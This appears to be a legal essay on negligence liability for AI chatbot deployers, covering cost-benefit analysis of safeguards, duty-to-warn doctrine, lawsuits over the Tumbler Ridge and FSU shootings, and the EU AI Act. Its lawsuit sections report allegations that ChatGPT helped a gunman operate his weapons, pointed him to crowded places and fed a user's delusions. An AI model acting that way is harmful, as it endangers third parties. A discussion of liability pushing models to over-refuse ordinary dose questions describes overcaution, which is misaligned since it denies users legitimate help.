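The following figures are invented. A deployer has 100 million users who each have 500 conversations a year, or 50 billion in all. Without a certain safeguard, the assistant's answers cause 100 serious injuries a year, one for every million users. A court would put the loss from each injury at $10 million. The safeguard detects conversations that seem dangerous and replaces the usual answer with a cautious one and a helpline number. It prevents 40 of the 100 injuries each year, and so $400 million in losses.

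The safeguard costs a fixed $30 million a year plus 20 cents a user, which comes to $50 million. It also mistakenly interrupts one in a thousand ordinary conversations, or 50 million in all. If each interruption costs the user $2 in lost help and annoyance, that adds $100 million. The total burden is $150 million, well below $400 million, so the deployer is careless if it omits the safeguard.

| Change to the assumptions | Loss prevented ($m) | Total burden ($m) | Careless to omit it? |
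| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 400 | 150 | Yes |
| Running costs double | 400 | 200 | Yes |
| Safeguard prevents 10% of injuries | 100 | 150 | No |
| Ten injuries a year instead of 100 | 40 | 150 | No |
| Each mistaken interruption costs $10 | 400 | 550 | No |
| One ordinary conversation in 200 interrupted | 400 | 550 | No |
| 5 million users instead of 100 million | 20 | 36 | No |

Doubling the engineering cost does not change whether the deployer must act. That depends much more on how well the safeguard works and how much it burdens the people it interrupts by mistake, both of which are hard to measure.

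OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that its latest changes had cut by 65% the responses to suicidal users that fell short of its own standards. Nobody knows how many injuries that reduction represents. Outside tests can give very different results. Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*, updated in October 2026, describes more than a dozen new test accounts linked to a parent's, on which testers explicitly discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating. No parent's account received an alert. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 (Phoenix) reported OpenAI's reply in *OpenAI首份青少年报告* (2026). OpenAI said that alerts can take hours to become active after accounts are linked, and that most of the tests had probably finished by then. The testers replied that some of the accounts had been linked for long enough.

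The harm from mistaken interruptions is just as uncertain. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that earlier mental-health restrictions had made ChatGPT less useful to many people without mental-health problems, according to *OpenAI data suggests 1 million users discuss suicide with ChatGPT weekly*. The safeguard OpenAI described in May 2026 gives the model short notes about warning signs in a user's earlier conversations. In OpenAI's tests, it improved safe responses in difficult suicide and self-harm cases by 39% across separate conversations, and users showed no meaningful preference between ordinary chats with and without it. If similar results hold in everyday use, a deployer will find it harder to argue that protecting a few people makes the service worse for everyone else.

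### Per use, per user or per deployment

In the worked case, 100 injuries in 50 billion conversations is a risk of only one in 500 million per conversation, but the safeguard is still worth its cost. It costs about 0.3 cents per conversation and prevents about 0.8 cents of loss. The comparison gives the same result per conversation or in total, as long as B and P cover the same number of conversations.

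Lawyers on each side have good reason to compare a figure for one conversation with a figure for the whole deployment. The defence will compare a one in 500 million risk of harm per conversation with a total bill of $150 million. The plaintiff will compare a hundred injuries a year with the trivial cost of adding a helpline number to one conversation. A court can avoid both errors by looking at the decision the plaintiff criticises. A company decides once, for everybody, whether to train a model differently or install a filter, so the court should count the harms and costs of the whole deployment. If the complaint is that a moderator read a particular conversation and did nothing, the court should ask how dangerous that conversation looked.

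Counting per user makes sense when the deployer can tell some users apart from the rest. Suppose that all 100 injuries fall on 150,000 people who have shown explicit signs of suicidal intent. Their risk is one in 1,500 a year, although the average across all users is still one in a million. A precaution that prevents 40% of the injuries is worth up to about $2,700 a year for each person in that group, enough to pay for some human attention. That would be far too much to spend on every user, so the average would make it seem reasonable to do nothing for people the company could have found and helped. The average matters even less when staff know that a particular user is dangerous.

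### Does counting everyone make every large deployer negligent?

A deployer is not automatically negligent, even if somebody is certain to be hurt across all its conversations. Under the Hand formula, the plaintiff still has to identify a precaution that was worth taking. A deployer with ten times as many users has ten times as many injuries to prevent, but the burden of precautions grows too, because they interrupt ten times as many ordinary conversations.

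Fixed costs are the exception, and they make a large company more likely to have to adopt a safeguard. In the worked case, each user adds $4 of prevented loss and $1.20 of burden, which leaves $2.80 per user to cover the safeguard's fixed cost of $30 million. The safeguard therefore becomes worthwhile at about 11 million users. A smaller deployer may reasonably do without it, unless it can buy the same protection cheaply from the developer of its model.

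The objection is stronger where a court asks only whether the risk was substantial, as Lord Reid did in *Bolton*, because a large enough audience would make almost any risk substantial and the court would never consider the benefits. *The Wagon Mound (No 2)* largely fixed this by allowing a defendant to justify not acting on a small risk.

In practice, the jury meets the family of the person who died but not the 50 million people whose conversations a filter would have interrupted. It may also dislike a company that calculated whether a precaution was worth taking. In *Grimshaw v. Ford Motor Co.* (1981), a California court upheld $3.5 million in punitive damages, which punish a defendant on top of compensating the plaintiff, after evidence that Ford knew of dangers in the Pinto's fuel system and delayed inexpensive repairs to save money. Ramakrishnan thinks that judges may need to dismiss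 many weak claims early for such reasons. They have done so before. According to the Restatement's commentary, car dealers have no duty to check that customers hold a valid driving licence, although some buyers will certainly drive badly.

### The risk that remains after reasonable care

The safeguard in the worked case prevents 40 injuries a year and leaves 60. If no other worthwhile precaution exists, the deployer has taken reasonable care, so those 60 people get no compensation under negligence law, and the $600 million they lose does not appear in the company's accounts.

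Gabriel Weil, a law professor, thinks the developers of the most advanced AI should pay for this remainder. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, Weil compares their work to blasting with dynamite and keeping a tiger, and argues for the same strict liability. A developer that had to pay for every injury would also have to consider whether a system was worth releasing. The Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) outlines a model bill along similar lines, limited to catastrophic harm caused by frontier developers.

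In a July 2026 manuscript that Ramakrishnan discusses, Weil adds that courts judging negligence look for a precaution the defendant failed to take, so they have nothing to fault when the harm comes from "emergent behaviors that current science cannot predict or prevent". Ramakrishnan disagrees, because a jury can find that releasing the system was itself careless. Lord Reid made the same point about cricket grounds, and Pennsylvania's highest court held in *Lance v. Wyeth* (2014) that a drug company is negligent if it sells a drug that it should know is too harmful for anyone to use. Ramakrishnan also found no case in which an AI developer argued in its defence that its model's dangerous behaviour was impossible to predict. The developers all said that they had taken reasonable precautions.

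This answers Weil where the release was a mistake, but it does not help the 60 people injured by a system that was worth releasing. For those cases, Ramakrishnan defends negligence on the ground that a developer captures only part of the good its model does, so making it pay for all the harm would make it too cautious. If it had to pay whenever someone used information about medicine doses for self-harm, it would train the model to refuse far too many ordinary questions about doses. Weil would subsidise the benefits instead. Ramakrishnan replies that a general subsidy would leave the developer with the same reason to refuse those questions, and that a subsidy precise enough to remove that reason would be very hard to run. This reply seems right for everyday information, but it is weaker against a rule confined to capabilities that could kill thousands of people.

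### Harms too large to pay for

Negligence and strict liability both deter less once the possible damage exceeds what a company owns. Ramakrishnan argues that this problem is worse under strict liability, and gives the example of a developer with $5 billion in assets whose model might cause $200 billion of damage. A basic safety programme costs $10 million and leaves a 1% chance of the catastrophe. An advanced one costs $50 million and leaves a 0.5% chance, and a comprehensive one costs $200 million and leaves a 0.1% chance.

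Under strict liability, the developer can lose at most $5 billion. Moving from the basic to the advanced programme costs another $40 million but reduces its expected payments by only $25 million, so the developer stays with the basic one. Under negligence, a developer that has taken reasonable care owes nothing. If a court would accept the advanced programme as reasonable care, adopting it saves the developer $50 million in expected payments, which is more than the $40 million cost.

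Ramakrishnan concludes that negligence gives a significant incentive to adopt both of the stronger programmes. But the incentive is too small for the comprehensive programme, which costs $190 million more than the basic one and saves the developer at most $50 million. The Hand formula clearly requires the comprehensive programme, since the last step costs $150 million and prevents $800 million of expected loss. Yet under a strict application of the formula, this developer would choose the basic programme if it cared only about money.

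In *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* (2024), Weil proposes wider use of punitive damages alongside strict liability, so that developers pay some of the damages for a catastrophe before it happens. When a system causes a smaller accident that could have been far worse, the court would add an award reflecting the larger, uninsurable risk the developer took. AXRP's *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (2024) presents this as a way to sue over disasters that are "nearly catastrophic".

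With the basic programme in Ramakrishnan's example, the expected catastrophic loss is $2 billion. If a smaller accident with the same cause had an even chance of happening first, an award of $4 billion would make the developer face the whole $2 billion in advance. If that chance were only one in ten, the award would have to be $20 billion, four times what the company owns. The plan therefore works best for dangers that are likely to cause smaller accidents first. It would also need new law, because American courts generally reserve punitive damages for outrageous or reckless conduct. In addition, the Supreme Court held in *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003) that awards of more than about nine times the compensation will rarely be constitutional.

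## When a user's wrongdoing is foreseeable

The Hand formula treats an injury caused by a chatbot's bad advice the same as one that a user inflicts on purpose with the chatbot's help, but judges are reluctant to hold one party liable for another's crime. For a long time, many of them held that a deliberate crime ended everyone else's responsibility for what followed. American courts have mostly abandoned that rule, but this reluctance still affects how they decide duty. That reluctance is central to three groups of lawsuits filed against OpenAI in 2026 by people whom ChatGPT users had harmed or threatened.

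### Superseding causes

A superseding cause is a later event that relieves a careless defendant of liability for what follows. In *Watson v. Kentucky & Indiana Bridge & Railroad Co.* (1910), a railway's tank car derailed and spilled petrol in Louisville. A bystander struck a match and caused an explosion. Witnesses disagreed about whether he was lighting a cigar or trying to start a fire. Kentucky's highest court held that the railway could be liable if he had been careless, but not if he had acted maliciously, because the railway had no reason to expect a crime.

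New Jersey's highest court took a different view in *Brauer v. New York Central* (1918). A train hit a wagon at a crossing, and thieves took the wagon's load while the driver was too stunned to guard it. The court held the railway liable for the stolen goods. The railway had put two detectives on the train to protect its own freight, so it plainly knew theft was a risk. A deployer that builds a filter to catch users who are planning violence will find it similarly hard to argue that it did not foresee such users.

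The *Restatement (Third)* follows the approach in *Brauer*. Under section 19, conduct can be careless because it foreseeably combines with someone else's misconduct or makes that misconduct possible. Section 34 applies the scope-of-liability rule from the shotgun example to cases where another person's act also caused the harm. A locksmith who gives a stranger the keys to a customer's house cannot avoid liability for a burglary by blaming the stranger, because the risk of burglary is what makes handing out the keys careless. He has a good defence if the stranger only uses the keys to scratch a parked car.

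English judges start closer to the old rule. In *Smith v Littlewoods* (1987), vandals set fire to an empty cinema and the fire spread to neighbouring buildings. The House of Lords held that the cinema's owners, who did not know that intruders had already tried to start fires there, were not liable. The same court had held in *Home Office v Dorset Yacht* (1970) that the government owed a duty to yacht owners after young offenders escaped while their guards slept and damaged a boat. The guards, unlike the cinema's owners, had control over the wrongdoers.

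### Creating a danger or failing to prevent one

Superseding cause matters only if the defendant owed a duty. Under section 37 of the Restatement, someone whose conduct has not created a risk of physical harm has no duty to prevent that harm unless an exception applies. For example, a passer-by who sees a stranger loading a gun has no legal duty to intervene.

In *Weirum v. RKO General* (1975), the defendant had created the risk. A Los Angeles radio station with a large teenage audience sent a disc jockey around the city in a red car, broadcast clues to his location, and gave cash to the first listener who reached him. Two teenagers chased him in separate cars at up to 80 miles an hour, and one of them forced another motorist off the road and killed him. California's Supreme Court upheld the verdict against the station because it was foreseeable that young listeners would race for the prize.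 The court also rejected the station's First Amendment defense, holding that the amendment does not allow physical injury "merely because achieved by word, rather than act".

One exception to section 37 is section 41, under which a person in a special relationship with someone dangerous owes reasonable care to anyone the dangerous person may hurt. The section lists parents of dependent children, custodians, some employers and mental-health professionals, but courts can add others.

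The rule for therapists comes from *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976). Prosenjit Poddar told a university psychologist that he intended to kill a young woman whom the psychologist could easily have identified as Tatiana Tarasoff. Campus police briefly detained Poddar and let him go. Nobody warned Tarasoff, and Poddar killed her two months later. California's Supreme Court held that a therapist who decides, or by professional standards should have decided, that a patient is seriously dangerous must take reasonable steps to protect the foreseeable victim. The court said that patient confidentiality must give way when disclosure is necessary to protect others from danger.

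California soon narrowed the duty. In *Thompson v. County of Alameda* (1980), a county had released a boy who threatened to kill some young child in his neighbourhood, and he killed one within a day. The state Supreme Court found no duty to warn, because he had not named or pointed to a particular child. A 1985 statute then limited therapists' liability to serious threats against a reasonably identifiable victim. A Florida appeal court declined to adopt *Tarasoff* at all in *Boynton v. Burglass* (1991).

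A person attacked by a chatbot user would therefore rather rely on *Weirum* than on *Tarasoff*. If the chatbot gave the attacker useful advice, the company helped create the danger, and the victim does not have to show that the company's relationship with the attacker resembled a therapist's with a patient. If her only complaint is that the company failed to call the police, she probably does have to show this. California's Supreme Court confirmed in *Brown v. USA Taekwondo* (2021) that plaintiffs who accuse a defendant of failing to protect them from someone else cannot use the *Rowland* factors as a substitute for a special relationship.

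Online services have won negligence cases on the ground that they owed the victim no duty. In *Dyroff v. Ultimate Software* (2019), a man died after buying heroin laced with fentanyl from a dealer he had met through a social website. A federal appeals court held that the site owed him no duty, because it recommended groups and sent notifications in the same way whatever the subject. Because a chatbot writes its own replies, *Dyroff* is a poor guide to a complaint about what the chatbot told an attacker, though it is a better guide to a complaint that the deployer failed to warn anyone.

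### Distracted drivers

In *Modisette v. Apple* (2018), a driver using FaceTime, Apple's video-calling app, hit a stationary car on a Texas highway at 65 miles an hour and killed a five-year-old girl. Her family argued that Apple should have made the phone block such calls while its owner was driving. They had unusually good evidence that Apple foresaw the danger, because it had applied in 2008 for a patent on technology to do this and explained in the application why it was needed. The California Court of Appeal still found that Apple owed no duty of care. It considered the connection between the phone's design and a driver's decision to misuse it too remote, and the burden of a duty on phone makers too great.

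Georgia's Supreme Court reached the opposite result in *Maynard v. Snapchat* (2022). Snapchat's Speed Filter printed a user's speed on a photo or video. Wentworth Maynard and his wife alleged that a driver was using it at more than 100 miles an hour when she hit their car and badly injured him, and that the company knew other drivers had used it at such speeds. The lower courts had rejected the claim, holding that manufacturers had no duty to guard against a driver's deliberate misuse. The Supreme Court held that a manufacturer must use reasonable care to reduce the foreseeable risks of its design, and that misuse by a third party does not automatically remove the duty. It sent the case back without deciding whether Snapchat had been careless.

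The outcomes differed partly because the California judges weighed the burden themselves as part of duty, while the Georgia judges left that to later stages of the case. The features also differed. Snapchat could have withdrawn the Speed Filter with almost no burden on anyone, and the filter arguably gave people a reason to drive fast. Blocking video calls in moving cars would have inconvenienced passengers, and FaceTime did not encourage anyone to drive badly. A company whose chatbot answers general questions about guns will compare itself to Apple. Its position is weaker if the chatbot adapted those answers to a plan the user had described.

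### Some users and this user

Apple knew that some drivers would make video calls, but it knew nothing about the driver in Texas. The law is stricter with a defendant that has information about a particular person.

Negligent entrustment depends on information about the particular user. Under section 390 of the *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, an earlier edition that courts still use, someone who supplies an object to a person is liable if the supplier knows or has reason to know that this person is likely to use it dangerously. In *Kitchen v. K-Mart* (1997), a K-Mart store sold a rifle to a man who had been drinking heavily, and he shot and paralysed his former girlfriend with it. Florida's Supreme Court held that she could sue K-Mart. The general knowledge that some customers will commit crimes would not have been enough to make K-Mart liable.

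"Reason to know" covers only facts that the supplier already has and from which a reasonable person would infer the danger. It does not require the supplier to investigate. The doctrine developed for cars and guns, so OpenAI can argue that it does not cover access to a chatbot, which is a service and not an object. But a gun shop loses control of a rifle once the customer leaves with it, while a chatbot company supplies its system again with every reply and can stop at any time. That seems a good reason to apply the rule to chatbots, at least once the company has the warning.

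The Supreme Court drew a similar line in *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), a suit under an anti-terrorism statute by relatives of a man killed in an attack on an Istanbul nightclub. They argued that Twitter, Facebook and Google had helped Islamic State by letting its supporters use their sites. The justices unanimously held that knowing in general that terrorists were among their billions of users did not make the companies accomplices. The relatives had not alleged that the attacker used the sites to plan the attack. Aiding and abetting requires more knowledge than negligence does, but both raise the question of whether knowing in general that some users will do wrong is enough for liability.

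American courts also disagree about how foreseeable a crime must be. Some apply the ordinary test. In *Vining v. Avis Rent-A-Car* (1977), a rental company left a car with its key in the ignition in an area where theft was common, and a thief drove it carelessly and hurt someone. Florida's Supreme Court allowed a suit against the company. Courts in Washington, D.C., require a heightened showing of foreseeability when the later act is a crime, and in claims about attacks on business premises, courts often ask for evidence of similar earlier incidents. In *Wiener v. Southcoast Childcare Centers* (2004), a man deliberately drove through a nursery's weak fence and killed two children. Parents argued that the nursery should have expected a car to come through the fence, since one already had by accident. California's Supreme Court rejected the claim because the nursery could not have foreseen a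 deliberate killing.

A heightened test makes sense where the defendant did nothing except fail to guard against crime, because almost anyone can foresee crime in general. It is harder to defend where the defendant's own system helped the criminal. Courts can deny a duty even under an ordinary test, as Canada's Supreme Court did in *Rankin's Garage & Sales v. J.J.* (2018). Two teenagers stole an unlocked car with the keys inside and crashed it, leaving one of them with a severe brain injury. The court found no duty because the evidence might have shown that theft was foreseeable, but not that a thief would drive dangerously and hurt someone. The court in *Vining* reached the opposite result on similar facts.

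### The Tumbler Ridge suits

On 10 February 2026, according to the authorities, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar killed her mother and 11-year-old half-brother at home in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, then five children and a member of staff at the local school, and then herself. Eight months earlier, in June 2025, OpenAI's systems had flagged her ChatGPT account, and the company had banned it but not told the police. According to one of the lawsuits, the flag was for "gun violence activity and planning". She opened a second account, which OpenAI says it discovered only after the shooting.

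Newsday (2026) reported OpenAI's explanation that it had considered referring the account to the Royal Canadian Mounted Police but decided that the activity did not meet its threshold. Sam Altman later apologised to the town for not alerting the police. According to Bond, the company's stated policy is to notify law enforcement when conversations indicate an imminent and credible risk to others.

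Seven families sued OpenAI in federal court in San Francisco in April 2026, alleging negligence, wrongful death, product liability and aiding and abetting a mass shooting, among other claims. Thirty people who were at the school sued on 2 September, bringing the total to 37 claims, according to Global News' *Tumbler Ridge shooting survivors among 30 new plaintiffs suing OpenAI*. The plaintiffs allege that OpenAI's investigators judged the chats a credible threat to real people and recommended telling the police, but that the company's public relations team overruled them. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, denied that the executive they name took part in the decision or that public relations influenced it. British Columbia sued on 21 September, also alleging that leaders rejected a staff recommendation, according to Jamaica Observer's *British Columbia sues OpenAI in US court over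 Canada school shooting* (2026).

This dispute over the recommendation matters a great deal to whether the company was careless. A company that sees a disturbing chat and reasonably judges it harmless has probably taken care, even if it turns out to be wrong. If trained staff judged the threat credible and someone overruled them to protect the company's image, a jury could easily find the company careless.

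The plaintiffs have two other difficulties. The flagged chats may not have identified any victim, in which case OpenAI will cite *Thompson*. The plaintiffs must also prove that a report in June 2025 would have prevented a shooting the following February, which depends on what the Canadian police would have done with it. They might do better to argue that OpenAI should have recognised a banned user who came back, since recognising the user would have required no help from the police.

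OpenAI has asked the court to dismiss the suits, for now because of where the plaintiffs filed them. *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits* (Weichel, 2026) describes dozens of motions in September in which OpenAI argued that courts and juries in British Columbia should decide the case, since the witnesses and records are there and local law is at issue. The province's premier, David Eby, blamed OpenAI for the new suits because it left mediation, according to *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits* (Winnipeg Free Press, 2026). The court does not appear to have ruled on the motions by early December. The choice of court matters because a Canadian judge would have to take account of *Rankin's Garage*, and Canada has capped damages for pain and suffering since 1978.

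### The Florida State University suits

Phoenix Ikner, a Florida State University student, is accused of shooting seven people on campus on 17 April 2025, two of whom died. Vandana Joshi, whose husband Tiru Chabba was killed, sued OpenAI and Ikner in May 2026. In *Joshi v. OpenAI Foundation* (2026), she alleges that Ikner talked to ChatGPT for months and that any human who read his messages together would have concluded he was planning an attack. ChatGPT allegedly identified his guns from photographs, told him that his Glock had no safety catch and, minutes before the shooting, explained how to load and operate a shotgun. *Lawsuit accuses ChatGPT of helping gunman plan FSU mass shooting* (Martin, 2026) reports that Florida authorities had disclosed that ChatGPT also told him when and where on campus to find the most people.

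An OpenAI spokesman denied that ChatGPT helped plan the attack, according to Observer Local News' *Lawsuit claims ChatGPT assisted in FSU shooting*. Other plaintiffs include Elizabeth Mall (*Mall v. OpenAI Foundation*) and Madison Askins (*Askins v. OpenAI Foundation*), who both also named Altman as a defendant. *Survivor of FSU shooting files lawsuit against Open AI* (Cross, 2026) reports another lawsuit, filed in August by a survivor, Reese Gourley.

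In Tumbler Ridge, OpenAI had already singled out the user. Joshi, by contrast, alleges that OpenAI built a system that neither refused to help Ikner nor alerted a human. In its September motion to dismiss, OpenAI denies that it could have known the gunman's plans and argues, according to Law360, that it had no duty to warn that could have prevented the shooting.

The argument about warning is strong in Florida, given *Boynton*, but the argument about knowledge is weaker. In *McCain v. Florida Power* (1992), Florida's Supreme Court held that judges should decide duty by asking whether the defendant's conduct created a general zone of foreseeable risk, and should leave the details of the accident to the question of proximate cause. If ChatGPT gave a man with a loaded shotgun instructions for using it, in a conversation that already contained signs of his intentions, Joshi can argue that it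 created such a zone, even if no one at OpenAI had heard of Ikner. OpenAI's best reply is probably that gun manuals contain the same instructions, which works for each answer on its own but less well for the whole series.

Joshi also expects OpenAI to invoke section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a 1996 statute that protects online services from liability as publishers of information that others provided. She argues that ChatGPT creates its own answers. By October the parties were also arguing about free speech. Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit* reports that she told the court the First Amendment does not protect OpenAI's conduct. The judge does not seem to have ruled on the motion by early December.

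### Doe v. OpenAI

The closest match to a traditional entrustment claim is *Doe v. OpenAI Foundation* (2026), which an anonymous woman filed in San Francisco on 9 April. She alleges that months of conversations with ChatGPT led her former boyfriend, an entrepreneur, to believe that he had cured sleep apnea and that powerful people were watching him. She also alleges that after their breakup he used ChatGPT to write dozens of official-looking psychological reports about her and sent them out to humiliate her.

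Doe alleges that OpenAI's automated system deactivated his account in August 2025 for "Mass Casualty Weapons" activity, and that an employee reviewed the account the next day and restored it. The account allegedly contained conversations with titles such as "Violence list expansion" and the names of people he was targeting. In November she reported him to OpenAI as her stalker. She says the company called her report "extremely serious and troubling", promised to act, and did nothing. Police arrested him in January 2026, and he faced four felony charges over bomb threats and assault with a deadly weapon. A court found him unfit to stand trial, and the state was about to release him because of a procedural mistake.

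Doe's lead claim is negligent entrustment. If her account is accurate, OpenAI knew far more about this user than Apple or Twitter did about theirs, and it knew who his target was, which was missing in *Thompson*. But she does not have his chat logs, and she pieced together her account from the reports and emails he sent. Her injuries are also a problem, because she describes panic attacks, sleeplessness and fear, and Ramakrishnan notes that negligence law creates a duty to avoid emotional harm only in narrow circumstances. The ordinary rules may not clearly help a stalker's victim until he attacks her.

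The day after filing the complaint, Doe's lawyers requested an emergency order in an *Ex Parte Application for TRO and OSC re Preliminary Injunction* (2026). On 13 April, Judge Harold Kahn granted a temporary restraining order that required OpenAI to keep the man's access blocked. According to Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says*, the order also required OpenAI to give her lawyers his chat logs by 17 April. OpenAI said it had suspended the account on 8 April, when it first learned of the situation, which is hard to reconcile with Doe's account of her November report. The order did not decide whether OpenAI had owed Doe a duty, and no later ruling appears to have done so.

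Doe's suit and the Tumbler Ridge suits concern people whom OpenAI's systems had flagged. In a suit over another killing, the executor of Suzanne Adams's estate blames OpenAI for encouraging the delusions of the son who killed her. Courthouse News reports a ruling in a related federal case, but it addressed whether that case should wait for the one in state court.

### Ramakrishnan's middle position

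Ramakrishnan rejects both simple rules for misuse. Holding developers liable for all of it would be absurd. A model might teach a beginner to program well enough to break into someone's cryptocurrency wallet, or an efficient email tool might help a criminal spread malware. Ramakrishnan thinks almost no court would hold the developer liable in either case merely for releasing a useful model. Similarly, if a developer supplies a model to a university that carelessly adapts it to diagnose rare diseases, the developer should not be liable unless it had some reason to suspect the university of carelessness. This is close to the test for negligent entrustment.

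Some people in the industry have argued that only those who build specific applications should be liable for misuse, not the developers of general models. Ramakrishnan calls this indefensible. But the breadth of a general-purpose model does make its misuse harder to insure against, and Ramakrishnan compares the developer to the maker of a sound component that another company builds into a dangerous product. Courts have often declined to hold such makers liable, partly because the makers could not insure against every product that might use their part.

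Negligence law allows an intermediate answer. Judges can dismiss whole categories of claim on policy grounds, as they have with claims that car dealers should check customers' driving licences. They can also allow claims to proceed where the danger was severe or the safeguard easy. Releasing a model with powerful hacking abilities might still be reasonable if it helps defenders more than attackers.

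Ramakrishnan admits that this account leaves open where the lines should fall. The older cases suggest a starting point. A deployer's general knowledge that some users are criminals should rarely be enough to support a negligence claim if the system gave them the same help as everyone else. The claim should be much easier to make if the system adapted its help to a harmful purpose the user had made plain, or if the deployer had a specific warning about that user.

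### Objections to a duty to act on warning signs

Privacy is the most obvious objection to a duty to warn. People tell chatbots things they tell nobody else, and some would stop if they thought a company might pass them on. The defendants in *Tarasoff* made the same argument about therapy, and the court answered that confidentiality had to give way to a serious threat to life. But the economist Griffin Edwards compared American states that adopted duty-to-warn rules at different times, and estimated in 2014 that a mandatory duty increased homicides by about 5%. Patients may have confided less, or therapists may have avoided the most dangerous patients. It is hard to know whether chatbot users would behave the same way, but a person planning violence can already switch to a model that runs on his own computer, where nobody monitors it.

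False alarms are a larger problem for a chatbot company than for a therapist, because the company has far more users and very few of them are dangerous. Suppose a service has a billion users, 1,000 of whom plan a serious attack in a given year. An automated system that catches 90% of them and wrongly flags one in 10,000 of the others will flag about 100,900 people, fewer than 1% of them dangerous. Reporting them all would overwhelm the police and send officers to the homes of novelists, gamers and people in distress.

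However, companies do not have to report every flag. Suppose human reviewers keep 80% of the real cases and dismiss 99% of the false ones. The company would then refer about 1,720 people a year, of whom 720 are dangerous. At half an hour per flagged account, the reviewing would take fewer than 30 full-time staff. These numbers are invented, and real reviewers may do much worse, but the example suggests that, for a large company, the expense of reviewing is a poor excuse. A much better reason for caution is that the police would visit a thousand innocent people.

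Companies afraid of being sued might also report too many users. A company that stays silent may face a wrongful death suit, while one that wrongly reports a user rarely faces anything comparable, so its lawyers will tend to recommend reporting. This seems to be the strongest objection, and it is a reason to keep the duty narrow. One model is California's rule for therapists, which requires a serious threat against an identifiable victim, though it would miss someone planning to attack a school without naming anybody. A rule for chatbots could also cover threats against a specific place.

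Free speech is a weaker objection to reporting threats to the police than to liability for answers, because reporting does not silence anyone. Blocking a user does restrict speech, and Gadget Review's *A Judge Cut One Man Off From ChatGPT* objects that the judge in Doe's case cut off a man's access without considering his speech rights or hearing from him. The objection is fair for an emergency order meant to last several weeks, but a court could meet it with a prompt hearing. Liability for answers might make companies withhold lawful information from everyone, but First Amendment protection has limits even there. In *Rice v. Paladin Enterprises* (1997), a federal appeals court let the relatives of a killer's victims sue the publisher of a manual for contract murderers that he had followed. The publisher had conceded for the purposes of the case that it intended to help criminals. Chatbot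 companies will not concede that, so *Rice* is less useful to plaintiffs than its facts suggest.

### Whether monitoring users creates liability

If liability depends on what a company knows about a particular user, a company can reduce its exposure by avoiding that knowledge. Doe could not plead negligent entrustment as she does if OpenAI had never flagged her former boyfriend and had no way to receive her report. The Tumbler Ridge families would have had a much weaker case against a company that knew nothing about the shooter.

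Moderating content could also expose early online services to liability. A federal court held in 1991 that CompuServe, which did not review what people posted, was not liable for a defamatory newsletter. In 1995 a New York court treated Prodigy as a publisher, and so potentially liable, largely because it moderated its message boards. Congress passed section 230 partly to undo that result, and the statute protects services that remove objectionable material in good faith. It is far from clear that this protection covers a decision to restore an account or not to call the police.

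Monitoring can also create a duty directly. Under section 43 of the Restatement, a company that undertakes a service to protect others must perform it with reasonable care if, for example, its carelessness increases the danger or someone relies on the service. Plaintiffs can point to OpenAI's promise to notify law enforcement of credible threats. But they will struggle to show that anyone in Tumbler Ridge relied on that promise, or that reviewing an account and doing too little put people there in more danger than not reviewing it at all.

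Not looking for threats also carries legal risk. If a deployer's system helped create the danger, section 19 applies, and a jury can find the company careless for offering a powerful assistant to everyone without checking for obvious threats. Ramakrishnan argues similarly that a developer should not be immune when users harm themselves if it left out readily available monitoring that would have detected strong signs of distress. Ignorance therefore helps a deployer mostly against claims of failure to warn and negligent entrustment, but these are the claims that the Tumbler Ridge families and Doe most need.

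Courts could reduce that advantage by treating a company that does not monitor as if it knew what reasonable monitoring would have revealed. They could also be slow to treat a reviewer's honest mistake about an ambiguous conversation as careless. Under such a rule, OpenAI could not defend itself simply by proving it had never noticed the second Tumbler Ridge account. The jury would have to decide whether a reasonable company would have recognised a banned user who came back.

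## Foreseeable contexts when no purpose is fixed

Most of the people whom chatbots have allegedly harmed were students, patients and lonely people, rather than people planning a crime. They used an assistant in ways its deployer had not designed for or had forbidden. Product law has rules for such uses, but courts developed them for goods with a definite purpose, such as furniture.

### A chair used as a step

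Chairs are intended for sitting, but makers know that people also stand on them to change light bulbs, so standing is a foreseeable use. If the seat splits under an adult of ordinary weight, the maker is unlikely to avoid liability by arguing that the chair was meant for sitting. By contrast, the Restatement's 1998 volume on product liability gives the example of a student who climbs to the top bar of a chair's back to reach a high shelf and falls when the bar breaks. He has no claim because his use was too unreasonable for the maker to have to design against it.

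Courts have interpreted foreseeable use broadly. In *Moran v. Fabergé* (1975), a teenager poured cologne onto a lit candle to scent it, and the flames burned her friend's neck. Maryland's highest court restored the jury's verdict against the company. It was enough that Fabergé could foresee its highly flammable cologne somehow coming near a flame, even if it could not foresee this particular use.

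A company's marketing can also widen the range of uses it should foresee. In *LeBouef v. Goodyear* (1980), a drunk driver was doing more than 100 miles an hour when the tread came off a tyre that Goodyear had tested only to 85. Ford had fitted the tyres and had marketed the car on its power and its appeal to young drivers. A federal appeals court held that Ford should have warned about driving at such speeds.

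### Intended purpose and foreseeable misuse in the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act makes the same distinction. Its main duties fall on the provider, roughly the company that develops an AI system, or has one developed, and markets it under its own name. Article 3(12) defines the intended purpose as "the use for which an AI system is intended by the provider", including the specific context and conditions of use, as set out in the provider's instructions, advertising, sales statements and technical documentation. Article 3(13) defines reasonably foreseeable misuse as use "not in accordance with its intended purpose" that may result from "reasonably foreseeable human behaviour or interaction with other systems, including other AI systems". Standing on the chair would be foreseeable misuse in this sense, although nobody would blame the person who did it.

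The two definitions matter most in the rules for high-risk systems. Article 9 requires providers to assess the risks of both a system's intended purpose and its foreseeable misuse. Article 13 requires instructions that describe circumstances in which either could be dangerous, and Article 14 requires human oversight that aims to reduce those dangers. The intended purpose also decides whether a system is high-risk. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) explains that a system is high-risk because of its role in certain regulated products, or because its intended use is in one of eight listed areas, such as education or the administration of justice.

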